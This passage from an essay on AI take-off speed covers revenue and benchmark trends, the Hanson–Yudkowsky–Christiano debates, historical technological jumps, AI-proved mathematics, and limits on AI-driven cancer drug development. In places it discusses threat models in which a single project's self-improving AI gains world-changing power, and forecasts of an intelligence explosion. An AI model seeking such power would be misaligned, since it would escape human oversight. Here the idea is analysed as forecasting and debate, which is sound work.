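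Changes in the mix of companies can also look like acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue, another rough measure of how useful AI has become. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster.

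### Benchmarks and commercial interests

Higher scores don't always reflect greater general ability. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, and if Anthropic began doing more of this in late 2025, its scores would have risen faster than its models' usefulness. METR warned that the link between its measurements and broader ability is uncertain. Models also solve nearly all the tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so small differences on the few that remain affect the index more.

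Anthropic had a commercial reason to appear fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR had sole control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

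Anthropic also had reasons to appear slower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a company that treats a doubling as a warning sign may prefer not to announce one. Anthropic's cautious public statement in August is hard to explain if it simply wanted to exaggerate. Selective disclosure cannot explain the whole acceleration, because Anthropic's faster progress from late 2025 also appears in Epoch AI's scores for publicly available models.

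## Has past progress come gradually or in jumps?

A company can double its pace of progress without any sudden change in what its models can do. But in the classic argument for a sudden take-off, a system achieves little until its designers add one more piece, and then it achieves almost everything. Writers on AI have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether technology develops like that.

### Two debates

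Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it that year on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could go from obscurity to world-changing power within weeks or even hours by improving itself. Hanson expected many firms to improve different parts of the technology and to copy and trade advances, so that no project would get far ahead.

Hanson thought change could be fast. By his rough figures, the human population or its output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialised. Another speed-up by a similar factor would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But the first farmers and factory owners didn't take over the world, because their know-how spread. Hanson thought innovation came from many small improvements, and he doubted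 that intelligence would come from one great insight. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's examples are weak evidence about a mind that can redesign itself.

Christiano made the case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, he argued, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. If the powerful system could run a chip factory alone, the slightly worse one could run it with a few human supervisors, which would be worth billions. Companies would sell it, competitors would respond, and the economy would be changing fast before the powerful system arrived. A jump would require the worse version to be almost worthless or everybody to overlook it.

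Yudkowsky thinks progress can come either gradually or in jumps. A reactor in which each neutron produces 0.99 new ones is only slightly worse than Fermi's, but its reaction dies out. Similarly, an AI could lack one essential piece, and companies can't invest in a piece that nobody has identified.

His main historical evidence is our own species. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have walked on the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so large gains were easily available once selection began to favour something close to that ability. AI companies train every model to be useful, so they are less likely to miss such gains. Hanson puts more weight on culture. *Homo sapiens*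 is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so most of our power came from accumulated knowledge, with little change in the brain.

These replies weaken the analogy but don't refute it. Some change in the brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge at all, and current models may lack something comparable, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. An AI that gained that ability could draw on existing human knowledge straight away.

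In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they differed. They found few, because Yudkowsky also thought fairly ordinary progress was possible until near the end. They did differ on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and progress can come earlier than expected without being sudden.

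### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group, searched for jumps in almost forty technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It chose many of these trends because someone suspected they contained a jump, so jumps are more common in its sample than in technological trends generally.

AI Impacts measured the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. For example, superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. The highest temperature at which a known superconductor worked rose from about 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to about 35 in 1986, or roughly 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material raised it to 93. At the earlier rate, that 58-degree gain would have taken about 140 years.

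By 2020, AI Impacts had found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress, at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. It had also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship several times larger than any before it.

Large jumps therefore do happen, but rarely, and their size depends on the measure. The atomic bomb released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure, and its size came mainly from its owners' willingness to pay for a huge ship. These two cases fit Christiano's argument, which concerns what people can get for their money. The telegraph fits it less well, because fast messages across the Atlantic were plainly valuable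 and no slightly slower method existed before the cable.

### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to provide examples of jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, got almost no three-digit additions right, while the largest got about 80%.

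Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. On a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were almost right, its scores improved smoothly.

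The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps in a row, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Errors per step | Task length completed half the time | Success on the 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4 steps | 0.000003% |
| 8% | 8 steps | 0.02% |
| 4% | 17 steps | 1.7% |
| 2% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% |

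The middle column doubles steadily. In the last column, the first three models look useless, but the model three generations later succeeds more than half the time.

Partial credit isn't always the better measure. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a rocket with one faulty valve may explode. When only complete success counts, the consequences do jump, even though the underlying ability grew smoothly. An observer who saw only the last column also could not have predicted which generation would succeed.

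Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that language models take only a short stretch of training to acquire a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. This causes a visible bump in the loss curve, even though loss is one of the smoothest measures available. The jump is small and comes early in training, but it shows that networks can acquire a new mechanism quite abruptly.

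### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in math, followed exactly six months later.

The first result on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

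OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved the problem. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. The agents ran on an internal model that had been in training only since 28 August. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a version of the problem for fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

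The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Each zero has two coordinates, and under the hypothesis the first is exactly 1/2 for every zero whose position was in doubt. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed a day later that the proof is correct, after several independent programs had checked it.

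### A jump in ability, or a threshold?

There is some evidence of a jump. The Decoder reported that in August, OpenAI's Astra model could not solve any of the Millennium problems. Within weeks a new model had solved one, and OpenAI describes a "step change" in performance.

However, OpenAI changed the budget as well as the model. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates $100 to $1,000 for each typical result in a large batch that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had suggested in August that more computing power might be enough for Astra to succeed. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to give Astra the same 10,000 agents and the same hints.

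Slightly weaker results also came first, as Christiano's argument predicts. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and had already shown that speeds can become infinite in related equations when the force isn't smooth. By 22 August, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used AI models to get a checked proof for frictionless fluids with a smooth force. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI's system benefited from that work.

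The steps towards the Riemann hypothesis were even clearer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried and failed to prove it in the summer, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October batch then included a proof that no zero has a first coordinate above 7/8, the first result to exclude zeros from a strip of fixed width. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and this proof limits the error in the standard estimate of their number to roughly 10³⁵. Proving the full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly 10²⁰.

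*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's own timeline, which starts with an idea that OpenAI announced on the day of that release and ends with the proof on 16 November. Alpöge led the work to a promising analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Six weeks is very fast for such progress, but the work went through several intermediate steps, and a person took part in them.

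The Riemann proof surprised almost everyone. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A week before the proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one around 2035. These errors show how badly people misjudged the threshold. They are weaker evidence that ability itself jumped, because a steady rise can also surprise people who don't know how far it has to go.

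Counting solved problems makes a steady rise in ability look sudden, because open problems are the ones that people have failed to solve. A model somewhat weaker than the best mathematicians solves almost none of them. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and each new model improves by one standard deviation. A model three standard deviations below the average difficulty solves about 5 problems, the next one about 90 and the one after that about 630. The real figures look similar. By July, AI had solved 3 of the 50 unsolved problems in a benchmark described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems, as Leech and colleagues report. The two sets of problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither result requires a jump in ability.

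The best explanation for the mathematical record is that AI's ability rose very fast, passing the level of the hardest problems people had posed, and that budgets grew much larger. There may also have been a real jump in late August. The proofs did not always need a new kind of idea. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn called the October proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

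Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything a computer can test, including much of AI research. Williams thinks it equally possible that they don't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Comparing progress across several fields is one way to find out.

### Rates of discovery in three fields

Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, made such a comparison for METR in August. They collected public records of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

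The change was sharpest in security. OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. cURL, a tool for transferring data, went from 9 to 36 over the same periods, and at least 15 of the 36 were credited to AI or to AI security companies. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June, more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the total number grew by 45%.

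In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found that progress had probably accelerated, though this was harder to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known older lists, too few to establish a trend.

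None of the seven series on algorithms showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. These series matter most for take-off because better algorithms would drive a software feedback loop. But the lack of a clear acceleration is only weak evidence that the loop is absent, because AI companies have good reason to keep such discoveries secret. Differences in spending may also explain part of the contrast. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has spent anything like that on Stockfish.

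One of the seven flat series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, improved sharply soon afterwards. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, so lower is better. Between 2010 and 2024, the best proven value fell only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, and in November a proof that it can go no lower, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

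On AI Impacts' measure, the drop equals about 700 years of progress at the rate since 2010, but only about 15 years at the average rate since 1969, when the first improvement appeared. It is among the larger jumps in the history of technology if measured against the recent rate, but would hardly count as one against the longer average. The exponent describes extremely large tables, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make today's training runs faster. But in August the record showed "no sign of acceleration", so it gave no indication of what happened two months later.

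### What smooth curves can rule out

A smooth curve is good evidence against a large jump in whatever it measures, during the period it covers. For example, the steady rise of the ECI makes it unlikely that one discovery in the past two years suddenly doubled models' general ability. The history of AI products also counts against the oldest version of the sudden take-off theory, in which an obscure project goes from nothing to superintelligence. Weaker systems came first, and many people already use them. Hanson and Christiano have been right about this so far.

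A smooth curve can't show where the important thresholds lie. If AI could run a research programme unaided only once its error rate fell below some level, a steady decline in errors would produce an abrupt change in who does the research. Nobody could predict the date of that change from the curve without knowing the required error rate.

A smooth curve can also be fast. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, with *r* at 1.2, the second doubling finishes less than a month earlier than it would under steady exponential growth. Noisy measurements would easily hide that difference, but by the tenth doubling it has grown to two years.

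## Could a superintelligence cure cancer, and how quickly?

Curing cancer is the usual example of step 5, in which ability turns into results in the world. According to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August that saying AI can cure cancer is more of a cliché than an inspiration, and that most people find it deceptive.

### Many diseases with one name

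Cancer begins when changes in a cell's DNA, called mutations, let the cell multiply when it shouldn't. Different mutations can do this in different organs, and two patients with cancer of the same organ may have few mutations in common. Tumours also keep mutating as they grow, so a drug that kills most of the cells can leave a few resistant ones that grow back. A cure has to destroy or permanently control every cell that could restart the disease, including cells that have spread, while sparing the healthy cells that cancer cells closely resemble. Doctors can confirm that a cure worked only by waiting to see whether the cancer returns.

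Treatment has improved a great deal without a general cure. The American cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, and 70% of patients now survive for at least five years, according to figures Giani collected for an investment firm (*The Oncology Advantage*, 2026). Cancer will still kill more than 600,000 Americans in 2026.

In August, Moderna and Merck announced what Ynetnews' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026) calls the first positive late-stage trial of an mRNA cancer vaccine. For each patient, the companies analyse a tumour sample and make a vaccine that trains the immune system to recognise up to 34 features unique to that tumour. AI helps choose these features (Primack and Rychlewski, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026).

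The trial included 1,137 people who had had surgery to remove a melanoma, a type of skin cancer. All of them received an existing drug, and two-thirds also received the vaccine. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that after two years, 82% of the vaccine group were alive without a relapse, compared with 70% of the others. The benefit is large, but 18% of the vaccine group had still relapsed or died. It is too early to tell whether the vaccine helps people live longer, and the companies need separate trials for lung cancer and other tumours.

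### From target to approved drug

Drug developers first look for a target, usually a protein that the disease depends on. They then search for a molecule that acts on the target, reaches the right tissue and doesn't poison the patient, and they test it in cells and animals. After that come three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cover all kinds of drugs:

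| Phase | People | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | 70% |
| 2: Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3: Does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

At these rates, only about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Cancer drugs have historically done worse than average. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion.

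Suppose it takes 5 years to discover a drug and 7 years to test it. A superintelligence that discovered drugs instantly would cut the total from 12 years to 7, making the process only 1.7 times as fast. Greater intelligence would bring no further gain unless it also changed the trials. The table shows the effect of doubling the drugs' chance of passing Phase 2, and of also halving the length of the trials.

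| | Years from start to finish | Drugs that pass, per 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 6 |
| Instant discovery | 7 | 6 |
| Instant discovery, Phase 2 success doubled | 7 | 13 |
| The same, with trials half as long | 3.5 | 13 |

Doubling the success rate of trials would double the number of useful drugs they produce, though no single drug would arrive sooner. Halving the length of trials would also free hospitals and volunteers for new ones. With both changes, the same resources would produce about four times as many successful drugs a year.

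Andreas Bender and colleagues, in a review for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, compared the effects of equal improvements at each stage of drug development and found that success in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, matters most. Shaywitz, who co-wrote the review, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that much AI work nevertheless concentrates on finding molecules because good data are plentiful there.

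### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that progress could be much faster. He imagines AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* notes that this vision includes eliminating most cancers.

Amodei doesn't assume that intelligence can do everything. He discusses several factors that would limit it:

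- *The speed of the physical world.* Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years.
- *Data.* Biologists have many measurements, but few that clearly isolate the effect they want to study.
- *Complexity.* Changing one part of the body's chemistry affects many others, often unpredictably.
- *Human constraints.* Trials involve bureaucracy and regulations, some of which he considers unnecessary.
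- *Physical laws.* No amount of intelligence can get around these.

He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. His main argument is that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or altering living things. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Some discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

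Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. CRISPR stands out because it worked, but in 1990 it was one of many odd observations about bacteria, most of which led nowhere. A superintelligence would probably choose which observations to pursue better than people did, but it would still have to test many wrong ideas. Amodei partly allows for this. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not all of them will work the first time.

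We can also compare the progress Amodei forecasts with past progress. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about 1.3% a year since 1991. Another 50 years at that rate would roughly halve it, and 100 years would cut it by 73%. Less smoking and earlier diagnosis caused part of the decline, so it doesn't measure research alone. But the trend suggests that eliminating most cancer deaths would take close to the top of Amodei's range, or a kind of progress that the past few decades didn't bring.

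Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternative. Statistics supports him. In a trial with two equal groups, researchers need roughly

31 ÷ (ln h)²

relapses or deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard of proof. Here *h* is the risk with the new treatment divided by the risk without it. A drug that cuts the risk by 10% needs about 2,800 relapses or deaths, while one that halves the risk needs only about 65. A much better drug therefore needs a far smaller trial, or a shorter one with the same number of patients.

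He points out that regulators approved mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well. He also expects each problem to take a few attempts. Three one-year attempts, each building on the last, would fit easily into his 5 to 10 years, but three seven-year attempts would take 21. His forecast for cancer therefore depends heavily on finding treatments that work well enough to make trials short.

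### Why it might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world more in the way electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and spreading those products through society, each of which happens at its own pace. They argue that in fields where mistakes can be dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators slow it. They also warn that good test scores are weak evidence of practical value. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe a "big gap between models and products".

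Applied to cancer, their argument means that a program for designing molecules is only a new method. Someone still has to turn a molecule into a safe product, show that it works and make it part of ordinary care.

Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of adopting inventions, because once a drug exists, doctors generally use it. Medicine already has the regulators, hospitals and insurers it needs to adopt a new drug, whereas a factory that adopts a new kind of machine may have to reorganise all its work. So for a clearly effective cancer drug, slow testing is a stronger reason to expect decades of delay than slow adoption.

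Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about testing, at least for now. Amodei's example of COVID vaccines was unusually favourable. Governments paid for much of the work, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus spread so fast that enough of them caught it within months to show the difference between vaccine and placebo. Cancer trials can take longer because researchers have to wait to see which patients relapse. Regulators also demand trials because many treatments that look promising in the laboratory turn out to be useless or harmful, and better AI doesn't automatically change that.

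Part of the disagreement is about what AI will be. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as an autonomous superintelligence, while Amodei assumes very powerful AI and asks what would follow. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots and people, and invents new measurement methods. If AI remains a tool for analysing existing data, the historical pace of adoption is a good guide to how quickly it could help. That pace is a poorer guide if AI can redesign the research process, though even then it would have to wait for cells to grow.

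### What AI has done for biology so far

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and it earned its creators a Nobel Prize. Shaywitz considers it a magnificent achievement on a problem unusually well suited to AI. Decades of experiments had supplied correct answers for the model to learn from, and proteins fold similarly enough across species that a model can learn about human proteins from those of other organisms.

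AlphaFold's benefits are also quite specialised. Fengli Xu, an information scientist in Beijing, sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research. Few raise their hands, he told Sciencenews.dk (*Using AI gives researchers a career boost*), but 80–90% say they would benefit from a junior PhD student. The poll is informal, but it suggests that AI systems that can do research of many kinds could affect biology more widely than one excellent tool.

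General models can now operate such tools themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude designed new proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked. Specialists have traditionally needed weeks or months for each target.

A molecule must do more than attach to its target to become a drug. Shaywitz notes that databases contain over a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, argues that scientists are getting good at making molecules that act on a chosen target but often choose the wrong target. In 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairings in development involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed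 at it.

Earlier technical advances also failed to make drug development more productive overall. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, told Decoding Bio that reading DNA and designing drugs on computers had become much more efficient while the output of the whole process fell. AI may break this pattern, but faster discovery alone wouldn't show that it had.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

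The early trial results fit Koller's diagnosis. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, about 40% passed, close to the historical average. If Phase 1 success rises from 70% to 85% and nothing else changes, only 21% more drugs get through all three phases.

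The Phase 2 figure comes from a small sample, and evidence is still scarce. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites an analysis that found only eight AI drugs that had completed Phase 2. Some AI drugs have failed. Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics abandoned a treatment for the nerve disease ALS after an early trial, and Fortune (2025) describes a Recursion drug that was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working.

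By November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI lists zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, as the closest to approval. In two large trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. But its discoverers used physics simulation as well as machine learning, and their head of research objects to calling it the first approved AI drug.

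AI had a larger role in rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung scarring. Generative AI found both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. Each of the roughly 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results should arrive in October 2029. Even a superintelligence that appeared tomorrow couldn't shorten the year of treatment in that trial.

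Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May to bring its own drugs closer to human trials, according to Giani. Dubach considers it plausible but unproven that better protein models from such companies will raise Phase 2 success rates.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Some scientists already see the bottleneck shifting from generating hypotheses to testing them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would be an uplift of about 1.2 times. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

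Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. These problems don't as easily explain the growing backlog of untested ideas. The backlog has some benefit, since a scientist with more ideas can choose better ones to test.

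Scientists also use AI mostly for work at a computer. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academics who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and found little use for physical tasks. Hermle, Jones and Althoff, its lead authors, also modelled research output in statistics and computer science, which need little physical work. Output would roughly double with AI's current abilities and rise up to 16-fold if AI automated every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and the gain would be smaller in fields that need more laboratory work.

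Automated laboratories could help by running experiments day and night. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. They can also be extremely expensive. A superintelligence might design cheaper and more capable ones, but somebody would have to build them. Automation also can't make cells divide sooner. It can run thousands of experiments at once, which helps most when the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

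### Could simulation replace trials?

A computer can check a mathematical proof in hours. If a simulated patient were accurate enough, an AI could test cancer drugs almost as quickly, and the slowest part of drug development would disappear. This would shorten the timetable more than any improvement in designing molecules.

Nobody has the data for such a simulation. Biologists have measured hundreds of millions of individual cells, but under relatively few conditions. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million possible pairs. Testing the effect of blocking every pair in 100 types of cell would take 20 billion experiments, even without varying the dose or following the effects over time. The same experiment can also give different results in two laboratories, and what happens in a dish may not happen in a patient. Koller concludes that AI can't work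 out the missing biology from existing knowledge alone.

But a useful simulation doesn't have to cover everything. Koller suggests models of particular diseases, based on measurements of how human cells respond to experimental changes. A model that predicted only which patients would respond to one kind of drug could raise the success rate in Phase 2, although it couldn't replace Phase 3. An AI might also need far fewer than 20 billion experiments if it chose the most informative ones.

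Another way to shorten trials is to find a biomarker, an early measurement that reliably predicts a later result. For example, fragments of tumour DNA in the blood can reveal that a cancer is returning before a scan does. To show that a biomarker predicts survival after a new kind of treatment, researchers need to measure both in the same patients. Records from earlier trials help, but they may mislead if the new treatment works differently. Shaywitz adds that a company has little reason to pay for a biomarker that its competitors can use too, so public funding may be necessary.

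The melanoma vaccine shows that early measurements can mislead. During the first six months, while patients were still receiving doses, relapses and deaths were equally common with and without the vaccine. After that, it cut the risk of relapse or death by 58%. A trial that measured only relapses and stopped at six months would have missed this benefit. A good biomarker of the immune response might have revealed it sooner, but researchers would have needed long trials to learn which response to look for.

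Simulation is therefore likely to improve the choice of drugs first, then make trials smaller and shorter, and replace them last, if ever. A superintelligence could probably design many promising cancer treatments within months, but with today's testing methods, even the best would take a few years to reach most patients. Amodei's 5 to 10 years is plausible for great progress against many cancers if those treatments turn out to be much more effective than today's. It is too short to confirm a cure for all of them, because some breast cancers return more than ten years after treatment. Doctors would have to wait that long to be sure, unless a biomarker had proved reliable by then.

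## Which observations would tell a sudden take-off from gradual improvement?

Smooth past progress is compatible with both a sudden and a gradual take-off, and people who study the same data expect superintelligence at dates decades apart. A new observation can help decide between the two kinds of take-off only if one side expects it and the other doesn't.

### What rival forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. In November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts to much earlier dates.

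*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and is close to superintelligence. All the forecasters think the first milestone will probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance of reaching the second before 2028.

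Their simplest methods each extend one recent trend:

| Trend | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point, which is itself growing | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute.

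The group also runs a fuller model many times with different assumptions. After METR's assessment, it kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, as METR's estimates imply. In half of these runs, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. That date is later if the group keeps only the runs that also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because the speed-up grows less steeply in them than in most of the others.

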